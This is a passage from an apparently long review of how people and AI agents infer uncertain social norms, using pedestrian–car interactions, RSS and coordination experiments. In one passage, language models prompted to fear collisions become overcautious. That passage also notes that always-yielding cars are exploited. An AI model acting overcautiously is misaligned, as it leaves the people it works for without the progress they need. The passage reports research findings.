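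Oren and Meneguzzi avoid this problem by assuming that the observer knows what the others know about the physical world, such as which road is full of potholes. A visitor often lacks this knowledge. If she sees someone get shouted at for walking on the paint, she can't be sure the shout is a punishment for breaking a norm, because it might be a warning of danger. An apology from the walker would be better evidence of a norm.

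Pooling can also hide a norm that only some people hold. Suppose that ten residents and ten tourists cross the square. Nine residents detour and one walks through, while two tourists detour and eight walk through. An observer who can't tell the groups apart sees 11 people detour and nine walk through, and her probability for the norm falls from 0.2 to about 0.03. If she can tell them apart, she becomes nearly certain that the norm holds among residents but not among tourists.

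She could therefore be 97% sure that there is no norm when half the people in the square are following one. Oldenburg and Tan's agents could handle norms for particular roles because each role had a distinct appearance. But dividing people into groups leaves less evidence about each, which is partly why the cleaners' obligation died out. When the groups have no visible marks, the observer has to infer both who belongs to each group and what its norm is. In his review of norm identification, Alcaraz lists detecting such sub-communities and adapting to norms that drift over time as research questions.

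In pluralistic ignorance, people comply with a norm because they wrongly think that others endorse it. Chen and colleagues give the example of college students who believe that most of their peers want to drink heavily, though only a few enjoy it. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published the classic study in 1993.

Chen and colleagues simulated 50 agents, divided equally among five levels of preferred drinking. How much an agent drank depended on both its own preference and what it thought was normal. In some groups, agents assumed that the others drank as much as they wanted to. In other groups, agents allowed for conformity but assumed that everyone else shared their idea of what was normal.

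When conformity was moderate or strong, agents who allowed for it judged each other's preferences less accurately than agents who assumed that drinking reflected preference, even though the agents did conform. Small differences in their early experience grew, because each agent interpreted new evidence using its existing view of the norm. Each eventually became convinced that a single level of drinking dominated the group, but they disagreed about which. The simulation is simple, with fixed preferences and equal contact between all agents, but it gives a reason to be careful about assuming that others see the same norm, even when the rest of the reasoning is sound.

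Pluralistic ignorance could occur in the square too. Suppose none of the residents cares whether people walk on the paint, but each thinks the others do. They all detour, and each detour makes the visitor more confident of the norm. If she detours too, she adds to the evidence for the next newcomer. She can predict where the residents will walk because she is right about what they do and what they expect of each other, but she is wrong about what they want, so she may be surprised by how quickly they stop detouring once a few of them admit they don't mind.

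Sanctions would not necessarily correct the visitor, because a resident might tell someone off just to fit in. Vinitsky and colleagues designed their agents to punish whatever the group punished, and some groups ended up enforcing a norm favoring a berry that no member preferred. The visitor would learn more from watching what a resident does when he thinks he is alone in the square.

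## Reading slowing down and other movements as a signal to yield

The visitor to the town square could watch several people walk round the paint before she decided what to do, but a pedestrian at the kerb usually has only a few seconds to watch a single car.

### What a pedestrian can see

As a car approaches, its image on the pedestrian's retina grows. A car w metres wide and d metres away takes up an angle of roughly w/d, and at speed v that angle grows at a rate of roughly wv/d². Crosato and colleagues explain that people perceive a vehicle as approaching once this rate passes a threshold. For a car two metres wide travelling at 50 km/h, the rate is about a quarter of a degree per second at 80 metres and one degree per second at 40 metres.

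Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives d/v, the time until the car arrives if it keeps its speed, which researchers call τ (tau). In principle, she can judge the arrival time without knowing the car's distance or speed, but according to the same review, pedestrians rely more on distance. If two cars are both five seconds away, one at 30 km/h and the other at 60 km/h, more people will cross in front of the faster car because it is 83 metres away instead of 42. The faster car's image also grows only half as fast. Older pedestrians depend on distance even more, and children have trouble noticing that a fast car is approaching.

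Braking changes how quickly τ falls. At a constant speed, τ drops by one second every second, a rate of −1. If the car is braking just hard enough to stop at her feet, the rate is −1/2. Anything above −1/2 means the car will stop short of her if it keeps braking equally hard. For example, a car that starts braking from 50 km/h at 2.8 m/s² when it is 39 metres away has a rate of about −0.44 and will stop four metres short. Well before the car stops, she may be able to see that it is braking hard enough, but not whether the driver will keep braking that hard.

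### Four reasons to slow down

A driver who slows down near a waiting pedestrian may be yielding to her, looking for somewhere to park, preparing to turn, or hesitating because he hasn't decided who should go first. Only the yielding driver is enacting the norm that cars give way. The braking can look the same at first, but the car's later movement usually differs. A turning car settles at a speed suitable for the corner, a parking car moves towards the kerb, and a hesitant driver may brake, ease off and brake again.

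Suppose that half the drivers on a street yield, that 70% of those who yield brake early, and that 10% of the others also brake early. These figures are illustrative, not measurements. By Bayes' rule, early braking raises the probability that a driver is yielding from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.875

If he doesn't brake early, the probability falls to 0.25.

The 10% of non-yielding drivers who brake early are parking, turning or hesitating, so the figure depends on the street. With a side road just before the crossing, perhaps 40% of non-yielding drivers would brake early, and the posterior probability would be only 0.64. It would rise again if the car kept braking after passing the side road. Someone who knows where people turn and park can therefore learn more from the same braking than a stranger. Even at 0.875, one in eight drivers who brake early is not yielding,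 which matters when the pedestrian decides whether to cross.

### The same time to cross, a different manner of driving

In *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality*, Schmidt, Terwilliger and colleagues (2019) tried to find out whether pedestrians only judge if they have time to cross or also consider the driver's reasons. They recruited 22 people from around their laboratory at MIT. Wearing a headset, each participant walked out of a virtual alley, saw a car coming from the left, and either walked across its lane or didn't. Each participant encountered 15 driving patterns once, which gave 328 recorded attempts.

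The plan was to vary the manner of driving while keeping the available time the same, but the time was strictly the same only within two sets of three driving patterns. In each set, the car was eight seconds away and either sped up, slowed down or kept a constant speed. The final speed was 15 km/h in one set and 40 km/h in the other. Two yielding cars, which slowed to 3 km/h and kept rolling, took nine seconds to arrive. Some of the cars that drove oddly on purpose reacted to the pedestrian and so had no fixed arrival time.

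In the 15 km/h set, the car that sped up surprised twice as many people as either of the others, although all three gave people the same amount of time to cross. Several participants said its slow start, at 1 km/h, confused them. The deliberately odd cars surprised more people than any others, and participants trusted them less than the cars that yielded normally.

One of the odd cars stood still until the participant looked at it or came near the kerb, then lurched forward and stopped again. Some participants thought it was trying to frighten them. Others thought the driver had overlooked them and braked on noticing them, and one reported "high trust" for this reason. The questions mentioned only "the car", but several people talked about what "he" or "the driver" wanted. After a car had accelerated into their path, another participant concluded that it must originally have been stopping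 for something else, which is the kind of revision the four candidate explanations call for.

In the 263 attempts that did not involve patterns designed to prevent crossing, participants still crossed in front of the odd cars about 82% of the time. This may be because Schmidt and colleagues had asked them to act as if they were in a hurry. The study is fairly good evidence that people read intentions into a car's movement, but it does not show that those readings changed many decisions to cross.

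It also reports that at higher speeds and greater distances, most participants said the car was keeping a constant speed, whether or not it was. One car in the 40 km/h set had started at 106 km/h and was losing about 8 km/h every second. A driver who brakes like that a hundred metres away may think he has made it clear that he will yield, when the pedestrian hasn't noticed him slowing down.

### Why early, light braking works

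In the studies that Crosato and colleagues reviewed, pedestrians felt comfortable and set off quickly when a car slowed early and braked lightly. Harsh braking made them draw back.

Stopping distances may explain this. From 50 km/h, a car braking at 2 m/s² needs 48 metres to stop, while one braking at 6 m/s² needs 16. A driver who intends to give way can brake early and lightly. Hard braking close to the crossing is more typical of a driver who noticed the pedestrian late, and it leaves the pedestrian less time to see whether the car can stop in time.

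When a car yields, pedestrians tend to cross either while it is still far away or when it has almost stopped. In between, the gap is too small for comfort and it is not yet clear that the car will stop. Early braking gives pedestrians evidence during this period, but only if they can see it. People overlook slight changes of speed, so very gentle braking is not a useful signal.

### Planning a car's movements as a signal

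Extra braking can show a pedestrian that an automated car is yielding, but it also delays the car. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (Amann, Probst and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that balances the two. It generates many smooth ways of approaching the crossing, estimates how a pedestrian would respond to each, and picks the one with the best combined score for the passengers' comfort, the car's progress, and the pedestrian's progress and expected wait.

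The estimate depends on the time gap τ and on its rate of change, written τ̇. Each time the pedestrian looks, the probability that she decides to cross is

0.37 / (1 + e^(−1.7(τ̇ − 0.5))) + 0.63 / (1 + e^(−1.2(τ − 5)))

The first term rises as the car shows clearer signs of yielding, and the second rises with the gap. In the model, she looks once a second and makes a new decision each time.

Suppose the car is 40 metres away at 10 m/s, so the gap is four seconds. If it keeps its speed, the gap shrinks to three seconds and then two, and the probability that the pedestrian decides to cross within three looks is about 27%. If it slows just enough to hold the gap at four seconds, τ̇ (the rate at which the gap changes) is zero and the probability is about 59%. That takes about 2.5 m/s² of braking at first, twice what the car would need to stop where she is standing, and the extra braking shows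 her that the car is yielding.

Amann and colleagues measure implicit communication by the highest value that τ̇ reaches. A value of −1 means that the car never gave any sign of yielding. They ran the planner from three distances, always starting at 10 m/s:

| Starting distance | Time gap | Plan with the lowest joint cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 3 s | Keep a constant speed and go first |
| 40 m | 4 s | Brake until the time gap grows, so that the pedestrian goes first |
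| 90 m | 9 s | Speed up slightly, since she will probably cross at once |

Over a wider range of speeds and distances, the planner signaled most strongly when the gap was just long enough to make yielding worthwhile. It signaled less strongly as the gap grew, and added no signal when the gap was very long. If a pedestrian didn't cross during a long gap, the planner would start again from the shorter distance and signal more strongly.

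These results come from simulation, and the simulated pedestrian follows the same formula the planner uses to predict her. Amann and colleagues based the formula on earlier experiments but have not tested the planner on people, and they call the results preliminary. In the 30-metre case, the formula still gives a roughly 15% chance that the pedestrian decides to step out within three looks. The joint cost has no term for hitting her, so a real car would need a separate safeguard before it drove on.

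### Adding a display

Automated cars could also use lights, symbols or text to show what they are about to do. *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compared several additions to a car's exterior. The researchers recruited 61 people aged 18 to 27 and analysed data from 60. Each participant watched 50 short videos of a car approaching at 50 km/h on a road without a crossing, and pressed a key when it seemed safe to cross. After three seconds, the car either kept its speed or braked steadily and stopped four metres away.

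The car had a visible driver, no driver, a text label identifying it as automated, the label and a roof radar, or the label, the radar and a display on the grille. The display showed a moving pedestrian symbol if the car was yielding. When the car yielded, the averages were:

| Exterior | Time until the participant crossed | Clarity, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible driver | 8.6 s | 7.5 |
| No driver | 8.6 s | 7.2 |
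| Text label | 8.6 s | 7.1 |
| Label and radar | 8.7 s | 7.4 |
| Label, radar and display | 7.5 s | 8.7 |

Only the display made people cross sooner. The label and radar drew more glances but didn't help anyone decide, although over 65% of participants said afterwards that the label was important to them. A pedestrian can learn from a label what kind of driver she is dealing with, but not what the car will do.

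The car's movement mattered far more than its exterior. Participants waited for the car to pass in 92% of trials when it kept its speed, and crossed in front of it more than 90% of the time when it yielded. A flashing symbol on a car that was not yielding made the message seem clearer but did not significantly change when people crossed, though the share who crossed in front rose slightly.

The display saved time by getting participants to set off earlier, which is also why it carries a risk. The yielding car stopped eight seconds into the video. The average participant set off just over half a second after that without the display, but about half a second before it with the display, while the car was still moving at walking pace. This is harmless if the display is accurate. But Lyu and colleagues always matched the display to the car's movement, so they could not find out what people would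 do if a car showed the pedestrian symbol and kept going.

Crosato and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether pedestrians check a car's display against its movement. In some studies, displays did not make people more willing to cross when the car failed to yield or braked aggressively, which suggests that they were checking. Other researchers warn that people who trust displays too much may pay too little attention to the movement, which is dangerous if the display fails. A display that reads "OK TO CROSS" could make this worse, because pedestrians find it more compelling than "STOPPING". They can check "STOPPING" by watching the car, but "OK TO CROSS" also implies that the rest of the road is safe, when the car may not have detected traffic in the next lane.

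The preference for movement extends beyond automated cars. Schumann and colleagues cite findings that road users communicate more through implicit signals than explicit ones. They also cite studies in which road users adjusted to each other mainly where no lights or signs controlled the traffic. Without those controls, they have to predict each other's actions from movement.

### Teaching agents to negotiate by movement

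Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, studied this kind of negotiation in a simple computer game. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car, on straight paths that crossed. They could only speed up or slow down, and a round lasted about six seconds. Each player started with 50 points and lost points for time spent changing speed. The first to cross gained 50. A collision left the car's player with −100 points and the pedestrian's player with −150.

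The 96 participants played in groups of three, with a computer-controlled player as the fourth, and did not know who they were facing. This produced 3,456 rounds between people. Yang and colleagues sorted these rounds by the two players' combined score and looked for what distinguished the high-scoring ones. They describe three principles.

**Outcome predictability** means that both players can tell early how the round will end. A neural network trained on the recorded rounds estimated the probabilities of three outcomes, namely pedestrian first, car first and collision. The uncertainty at any moment is the entropy of these probabilities:

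h = −Σ p log₂ p

The uncertainty h is 1.58 if the three outcomes are equally likely, and 0.57 if one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each. It fell quickly in the best rounds but stayed high until late in rounds that ended in a collision.

**Value alignment** means that one player pushes ahead while the other gives way. Yang and colleagues gave each player an angle from 0° (complete self-interest) to 90° (complete altruism). Two angles are complementary if they add up to about 90°. A lower sum means that both players are pushing ahead, and a higher sum means that both are holding back. The angles are calculated from how far and how fast each player has moved, so they describe movement more than values, and a player who slows down because he isn't concentrating would look generous.

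**Advantage awareness** means the player with the better starting position or speed goes first and the other accepts this. The car also tended to go first from an even start, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its smaller collision penalty.

They then tested whether the principles would help language models. At 6,924 moments from the recorded rounds, a model controlled one player for two seconds while the other player's recorded movements continued. With only a description of the game, three of the five models had a higher estimated risk of collision than people, without being more likely to get across first. A fourth took more risks and went first more often, and the fifth was safe but too cautious. Asking the models to infer the other player's intentions first did not reliably help. Telling them to fear collisions made them safer but overcautious. Adding the three principles reduced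 the estimated risk below the human level for three models, and those models went first about as often as people did.

The models were too slow to play live, so Yang and colleagues trained small neural networks to copy the choices that one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had made under each set of instructions. Another 24 people each played 72 rounds against these agents, believing that their opponents were people or the original computer-controlled player. The agent based on the three principles and its human partner together scored nearly four times as much as the baseline agent and its partner, and 43% more than pairs of people had in the first experiment.

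The gain was fourfold mostly because the baseline agent played badly. Compared with the agent that had simply learned to avoid collisions, the gain was 12%. The agent with the principles also had more information, because its model's instructions included running figures for the uncertainty and for both players' angles, so some of its advantage may have come from those figures rather than the principles.

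The 43% gain is more impressive, but the scoring magnifies it. The published averages imply that two people together scored about 84 points a round, while a person and the agent scored about 120. A pair loses 250 points in a collision, which leaves them 370 points worse off than a round worth 120. Avoiding one extra collision in every ten rounds would be enough to explain the whole gain. Most of the gain went to the human partner, who averaged 68 points to the agent's roughly 52.

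Other tests give more reason to think the principles themselves matter. Agents trained to copy people's moves did not perform as well as the agent with the principles, and those trained only on the best rounds did worse than those trained on a wider range. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agents trained only on the best rounds never learned how to recover from a bad start. When each agent played against a copy of itself, the agents without advantage awareness did poorly. Two identical players need some difference between them to settle who goes first, such as a head start.

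It is much less certain that these findings would hold on a road. The players could see each other's position throughout, could not turn or park, and lost only points if they crashed. In the game, a car that slowed down was either giving way or hesitating, so the agents avoided most of the ambiguity a pedestrian faces at the kerb. The comparison with human pairs also involved different groups of people, and the second group was small.

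The principles may not all be norms, either. Predictability and complementary movement describe a round that is going well, whoever goes first. Only advantage awareness concerns who should go first, and the study did not test whether the players expected this of each other or would have objected to a breach. The part of advantage awareness that concerns penalties would also transfer badly. The agent's instructions encouraged the car to be more assertive because it had less to lose from a collision, and the pedestrian to be more careful because she had more to lose. A car that followed this advice at a crossing where drivers must give way to pedestrians would break the norm that the pedestrian was relying on.

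## Choosing a safe response to an uncertain norm

The pedestrian who saw a car brake early could be 87.5% sure that it was yielding. Whether that is sure enough depends on what she could gain or lose by crossing. Suppose she gains 5 by crossing if the car yields, loses 1,000 if it doesn't, and gets 0 by waiting. If p is the probability that the car is yielding, the expected value of crossing is

5p − 1,000(1 − p)

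This is positive only if p is above 1,000/1,005, or about 0.995. At 0.875 it is about −121, so she should wait.

She should cross only if the odds that the car is yielding are better than 200 to 1, the ratio of her possible loss to her possible gain. Early braking has brought the odds to 7 to 1, so further evidence can change her decision only if it is at least 29 times as likely from a yielding car as from one that isn't yielding. Suppose the car comes to a full stop, which is 50 times as likely if it is yielding. The odds rise to 350 to 1, a probability of about 0.997, and crossing now has an expected value of about 2.1. If the driver had instead nodded, and a nod was only ten times as likely from a yielding car, the odds would have risen to 70 to 1 and she should still have waited.

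These payoffs are convenient but not realistic. Someone who took a 1 in 351 risk twice a day could expect to be hit within six months, so a real pedestrian should count a collision as far worse than 200 short waits. However, the calculation also assumes that every driver who isn't yielding will hit her, when many would brake hard if she stepped out. If nine in ten of them would miss her, the threshold falls to about 0.95, which is still above 0.875, so she should wait.

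### What waiting buys

While the car is still slowing, the pedestrian can cross at once, let it pass, or watch a little longer before deciding. Suppose 90% of yielding drivers come to a full stop, compared with 1.8% of the others. If she crosses only when the car stops, she crosses safely with probability 0.875 × 0.9, or 0.7875, and steps in front of a driver who isn't yielding with probability 0.125 × 0.018, or 0.00225. The expected value of this plan is about 1.7, so it is better than letting the car pass as long as the loss from the delay is less than that.

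Waiting has this value only because the evidence might change what she does. If the nod were the only signal she could see, she would stay at the kerb whether or not it came, so watching for it would gain her nothing.

A full stop also makes a mistake less dangerous. If a car stopped four metres away sets off again at 3 m/s², it reaches her at about 18 km/h instead of 50.

The driver has to give the pedestrian time to use the evidence. In Amann and colleagues' model, the pedestrian will probably miss a slight, brief change in the car's behaviour. A driver who touches the brakes briefly and assumes that she has understood may find her still standing there.

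### Three policies

An agent could act on whichever norm is likeliest, maximise expected value, or guard against the worst norm that is still plausible. With the payoffs above, the policies lead to these choices and expected values:

| | After early braking | After a full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the likeliest norm | Cross (−121) | Cross (2.1) |
| Maximise expected value | Wait (0) | Cross (2.1) |
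| Guard against the worst plausible norm | Wait (0) | Wait (0) |

Acting on the most likely norm works well when mistakes do little harm, as when two people in a corridor must choose which side to pass on. It works badly when the signal is early braking, because it ignores how much worse a collision is than waiting.

Maximising expected value takes this into account, but it can lead to the wrong choice if the probabilities are wrong. Suppose the pedestrian is outside a station, where many drivers stop to drop someone off, so a full stop is only 20 times as likely from a yielding car as from one that isn't yielding. The true probability that the car is yielding is then about 0.993, and crossing has an expected value of −2.1. If she still uses 50, she will calculate an expected value of 2.1 and cross. She is unlikely to know from experience which figure is right, because few people see enough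 drivers stop and then go.

The pedestrian can guard against the worst plausible norm without knowing exact probabilities, but she may then stay at the kerb even when a car has stopped for her. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) gives a similar example for drivers. A child might run out from behind any parked car, but traffic would never move if drivers always assumed one would. The policy therefore depends on which possibilities count as plausible. If the pedestrian ignores those with a probability below 1%, she will cross once the car has fully stopped, because the chance that the driver isn't yielding is then only 0.3%.

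### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known attempt to draw this line for automated cars comes from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out that a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can do nothing to guarantee that none of them will hit it. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), instead aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

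RSS is an interpretation of the legal duty of care. It has five informal rules:

- do not hit someone from behind;
- do not cut in recklessly;
- right of way is given, not taken;
- be careful where visibility is limited;
- avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains how these become mathematics. For each kind of situation, there is a condition that the car can check immediately and a "proper response", a way of driving that avoids a collision if the condition holds when the response begins. For a car following another in the same lane, the condition is that the gap is larger than

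vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or larger than zero if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car, u is the speed of the front car, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car might accelerate by as much as a before it responds, and then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking it expects from the front car. With the example values Hasuo quotes (0.3 seconds for ρ, and 2, 4 and 8 m/s² for a, b and B), two cars at 50 km/h need a gap of about 18 metres.

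Once the gap becomes too small, the proper response allows the rear car its response time and then requires it to brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof that the rear car will not hit the front car assumes that the front car never brakes harder than B. Setting B higher makes this assumption safer but lengthens the required gap. If B were infinite, the rear car would have to treat the front car as stationary and would need a gap of about 30 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set such values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about each other.

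The rule that right of way is given, not taken, covers cases where someone does not enact the expected norm. A car with a green light has priority, but it must brake if another car is stuck in the junction and there is room to stop. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red signal, a driver with a green light may assume she will stay there and can drive at normal speed. If she steps out when the car is 40 metres away, it must stop for her. If she steps out at 20 metres, a car at 50 km/h cannot stop in time with the braking assumed above. Under RSS, the car is then not responsible for hitting her, but it must still take evasive action if it can do so without causing another accident. On a typical residential street, however, the pedestrian has priority and drivers must be ready to yield.

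RSS therefore uses the norm to decide what a car may expect and physical limits to decide what it must do if that expectation fails. If a car cannot tell which route another vehicle will take, its response must be proper for every route the vehicle might take. Mobileye's *paving the way toward safer roads for all* explains that in an emergency the car may break traffic laws to escape a collision, but it may not cause a less severe accident to avoid a worse one. The company argues that judgements of severity can miss something important, such as a baby in the back seat.

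### Criticisms of the model

Koopman and colleagues found a case that the distance formula misses. The formula compares where the two cars come to rest, but a rear car with better brakes can hit the front car before either has stopped. Suppose both are travelling at 25 m/s, the front car brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear car waits half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe gap of zero because the rear car needs less road to stop. But the rear car gains half a metre on the front car before it starts to brake, and another half metre before their speeds match. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the front car can brake harder than the rear one, so Koopman and colleagues add a term to cover it.

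They also show how much the safe distance depends on the road. At 90 km/h, a car on ice behind one with good grip could need a gap of about 700 metres. Because assuming the worst case everywhere would make the car useless, and assuming dry tarmac everywhere would make the proof worthless on ice, they propose proving safety separately for many narrow sets of conditions and letting the car estimate which set it is in. They acknowledge that the proof then depends on a probabilistic guess. Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, funded the work and employed Weast.

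Defenders of RSS accept that it depends on assumptions but argue that all driving does. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) says that human drivers also assume the car ahead will not brake like a racing car, and that the parameters let each society choose its own balance between safety and usefulness. This reply is fair, but someone still has to find out what local drivers actually do. *ScenePilot* (2026) calls the formulas intentionally conservative, which it considers desirable for cars on the road but unhelpful for generating difficult test cases.

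A more serious objection for norm-enactment inference is that RSS depends on knowing who has priority. *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (2019) argues that RSS never defines right of way or specifies when it passes from one driver to another. The paper adds that when no more specific rule applies, most people give right of way to whoever can occupy the space faster and more easily. Signs, lights and road types settle priority in most of the cases that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss. In a car park, their rules still determine when a car should brake, but drivers have to infer whose turn it is from what the others are doing.

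Researchers also disagree about how RSS assigns blame. Under RSS, a driver is responsible for a collision if he failed to make the proper response. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that departing from the proper response sometimes helps other road users. Hasuo, however, counts the clear assignment of responsibility among the model's main benefits, because manufacturers otherwise face unpredictable liabilities.

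*Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2019) proposes applying RSS to all modern cars, including those that people drive. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts it to driving services that do some of their computing outside the car.

### A siren and a full line

Sometimes an agent knows the norms but has to decide which one takes precedence. In *Normative active inference*, Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025) simulated a self-driving car that could move into the right-hand lane. A full line meant it should stay in its lane, and a dashed line meant it could cross. A siren meant it should probably make way for an emergency vehicle, whatever the line. If the car crossed a full line, other drivers honked.

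The car always preferred not to honk. It mildly preferred to reach the other lane in normal conditions, and much more strongly in an emergency. The siren therefore only had to change the car's belief about which set of preferences applied. Constant and colleagues take this idea from the economic analysis of law, where one view is that a legal rule works by changing the context in which people choose.

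The car's initial probability of an emergency was 12.5%. In its model, the chance of hearing a siren was 87.5% in an emergency and 12.5% otherwise. By Bayes' rule, hearing the siren once raises the probability of an emergency only to 50%, and hearing it again raises it to 87.5% if the situation has not changed in between.

Constant and colleagues ran the simulation under seven conditions, each with ten decisions. They tracked the car's confidence, meaning how sure it was about which course of action to take:

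| Line | Emergency | What the car did | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | No | Stayed in its lane | Low |
| Full | Yes | Crossed, despite honking | Jumped as it crossed |
| Dashed | No | Crossed | Low |
| Dashed | Yes | Crossed | Rose gradually |
| Full, then dashed | No | Waited for the dashed line, then crossed | Low |
| Full, then dashed | Yes | Crossed the full line, despite honking | Rose |
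| Full, then dashed | Began partway through | Crossed in much the same way | Rose slightly later |

Constant and colleagues interpret low confidence as useful vigilance, because a car that was certain there was no emergency would not respond to a siren. This is reasonable, but it means confidence is a poor guide to whether the car is behaving correctly. In the first condition, the car obeyed the full line even though its confidence was low throughout.

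The simulation is a limited proof of principle. Constant and colleagues chose the preferences and probabilities to illustrate the method, so it is unsurprising that a strong enough preference for making way outweighed the dislike of honking. They built the model for this one task, and it did not learn from experience, although they say it could learn its settings from how local people drive. The simulation also left out the risk of collision. A real car would have to check that the other lane was clear before crossing into it, and a siren does not show that it is.

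### When everyone waits

Caution can fail if both parties are cautious. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving would confuse other drivers and block traffic. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) turns one of their remarks into a sixth rule, that a driver changing lanes should not wait forever for a perfect gap.

Suppose a driver and a pedestrian both stop, and each plans to go once the other has clearly given way. As the seconds pass, each becomes surer that the other is waiting. If both become sure enough at the same moment, they both set off, see each other move, and stop again. They could break the deadlock by acting at random. If each starts with probability one half every second, the wait averages 1.3 seconds, but they start together a third of the time. Lowering the probability to one tenth reduces simultaneous starts to about 5%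 but raises the average wait to 5.3 seconds. Starting slowly is better than either, because someone who has only edged forward can still stop.

Some hesitation on real roads probably has a similar cause. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) compared automated and human-driven cars making left turns in a city. Pedestrians slowed down near the automated cars even though the cars moved smoothly. The paper attributes this to a lack of visible signs of yielding. Human drivers slowed more sharply at key moments, which may have reassured pedestrians. The explanation is tentative, but it fits the evidence that people overlook gentle braking, so automated cars may need to make it obvious when they are yielding.

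### When one side always yields

A car that always yields creates a different problem, because people who know it will stop no longer need to wait for it. The 4brad blog post *How's how robocars might drive in the most chaotic of cities* notes that a car using RSS yields in a game of chicken, since it does not take the right of way from someone who refuses to give it. The post calls this behavior reasonable but a problem.

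The delay can grow quickly as pedestrians become more frequent. Suppose pedestrians arrive at a crossing at random, all of them step out without hesitating, and a car needs five clear seconds to get through. If one pedestrian arrives every ten seconds on average, the car waits about 1.5 seconds. With one every two seconds, it waits 17 seconds, and with one every second, it waits more than two minutes. Human drivers get through partly because pedestrians are not sure the drivers will stop.

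Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, tested how people behave when a machine guarantees that someone will get out of the way. They paired 300 people recruited online, and each pair played ten rounds. In each round, both people remotely drove small robot cars towards each other on a single-lane road. Leaving the road to give way cut a car's speed by 75%. Drivers could earn up to $1.50 a round, but they earned less the longer they took, and nothing after 30 seconds.

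Some pairs drove manually, with only a warning when the cars got close. With automatic braking, the cars also stopped once before they met. With automatic steering, both cars swerved off the road at the last moment if neither driver had swerved. Some pairs had both systems. Half the pairs in each group could send two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" Each condition had 15 pairs.

Automatic steering removes the main reason to give way. Manual drivers were playing chicken, but when the car will swerve by itself at no greater cost than swerving by hand, going straight is never worse than giving way. Without messages, one driver gave way to the other in 34.6% of manual rounds, 48.6% of rounds with automatic braking and 4.7% of rounds with automatic steering. Shirado and colleagues also counted the rounds in which partners were taking turns to give way:

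| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both systems | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking gave people time to respond to each other. With automatic steering, they drove faster, seldom used the messages and were less likely to crash. In the groups with messages, drivers with automatic steering earned an average of $0.65 a round, compared with $0.56 for manual drivers, so losing reciprocity did not make them worse off financially. Pairs with both systems provide stronger evidence that losing reciprocity can do harm, because they would have earned most by taking turns but rarely did so.

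In a further experiment, 15 pairs lost automatic steering after the fifth round. Afterwards, they did not give way significantly more often than Shirado and colleagues estimated they would have with the system still on. This suggests that the habit of driving straight ahead can persist after the system is switched off, but five rounds with so few pairs are not enough to show how long it lasts.

Both drivers in a pair always had the same system, so the experiment never paired a car that yielded automatically with one that did not. The partners also met ten times, while most strangers in traffic meet once and cannot return a favour. The experiment is therefore indirect evidence about people who exploit cautious cars. It does show that a safety system can change what people expect of each other as well as how often they crash.

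### What keeps signals honest

A signal can justify a dangerous action only if very few people give it deceptively. In the full-stop example, 1.8% of the drivers who braked early but weren't yielding stopped anyway. If that figure rose above about 3.2%, even a full stop would no longer make crossing worthwhile, and every yielding driver would have to wait while pedestrians looked for better evidence.

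Drivers have little reason to fake yielding. In a game of chicken, if a driver pretends to yield and the other driver believes him, she goes, and he must then stop or crash. He is tempted instead to pretend that he won't stop, by speeding up or holding his speed, so that she gives way. If a car slows down and then goes, its driver therefore probably slowed for some reason other than to deceive.

Braking also delays the driver, which discourages faking, but this does little to protect a pedestrian at close range. A car rolling at 5 km/h ten metres away can reach her in about 2.2 seconds if it accelerates at 3 m/s², and she needs about 2.5 seconds to walk across a lane 3.5 metres wide. The honesty of a light or a wave depends more on the sender's reasons for being truthful. Constant and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could show its confidence with a coloured light on the roof. Other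 drivers could trust the light only if it consistently matched what the car did next.

Reputation can give drivers a reason to be truthful, but a private driver who misleads a stranger will probably never see her again. A company whose cars all look alike has more to lose, because someone who sees one slow down and then pull away may stop trusting the rest. Penalties can also give a reason to be truthful if someone can identify the car and prove what it did.

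None of this protects a pedestrian from an honest mistake. Even when a car's movement agrees with its signal, she should keep watching it as she crosses so that she can step back if it starts to move.

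## How well language-model agents infer norms

*NormGym* tests whether language models can learn norms from what others do and object to. Its starting example is a care robot on its first day in a new home, where nobody has written down where staff can walk without disturbing residents or how people line up for snacks. The robot's task is harder than that of a pedestrian at a crossing, who already knows which norms a driver might be following and only has to judge how likely each one is.

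### A newcomer in a café

Each community in the test has six to ten agents on a grid, including the newcomer. The others are simple programs that follow a norm the newcomer doesn't know. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model cannot just recall them from its training. They fall into four families:

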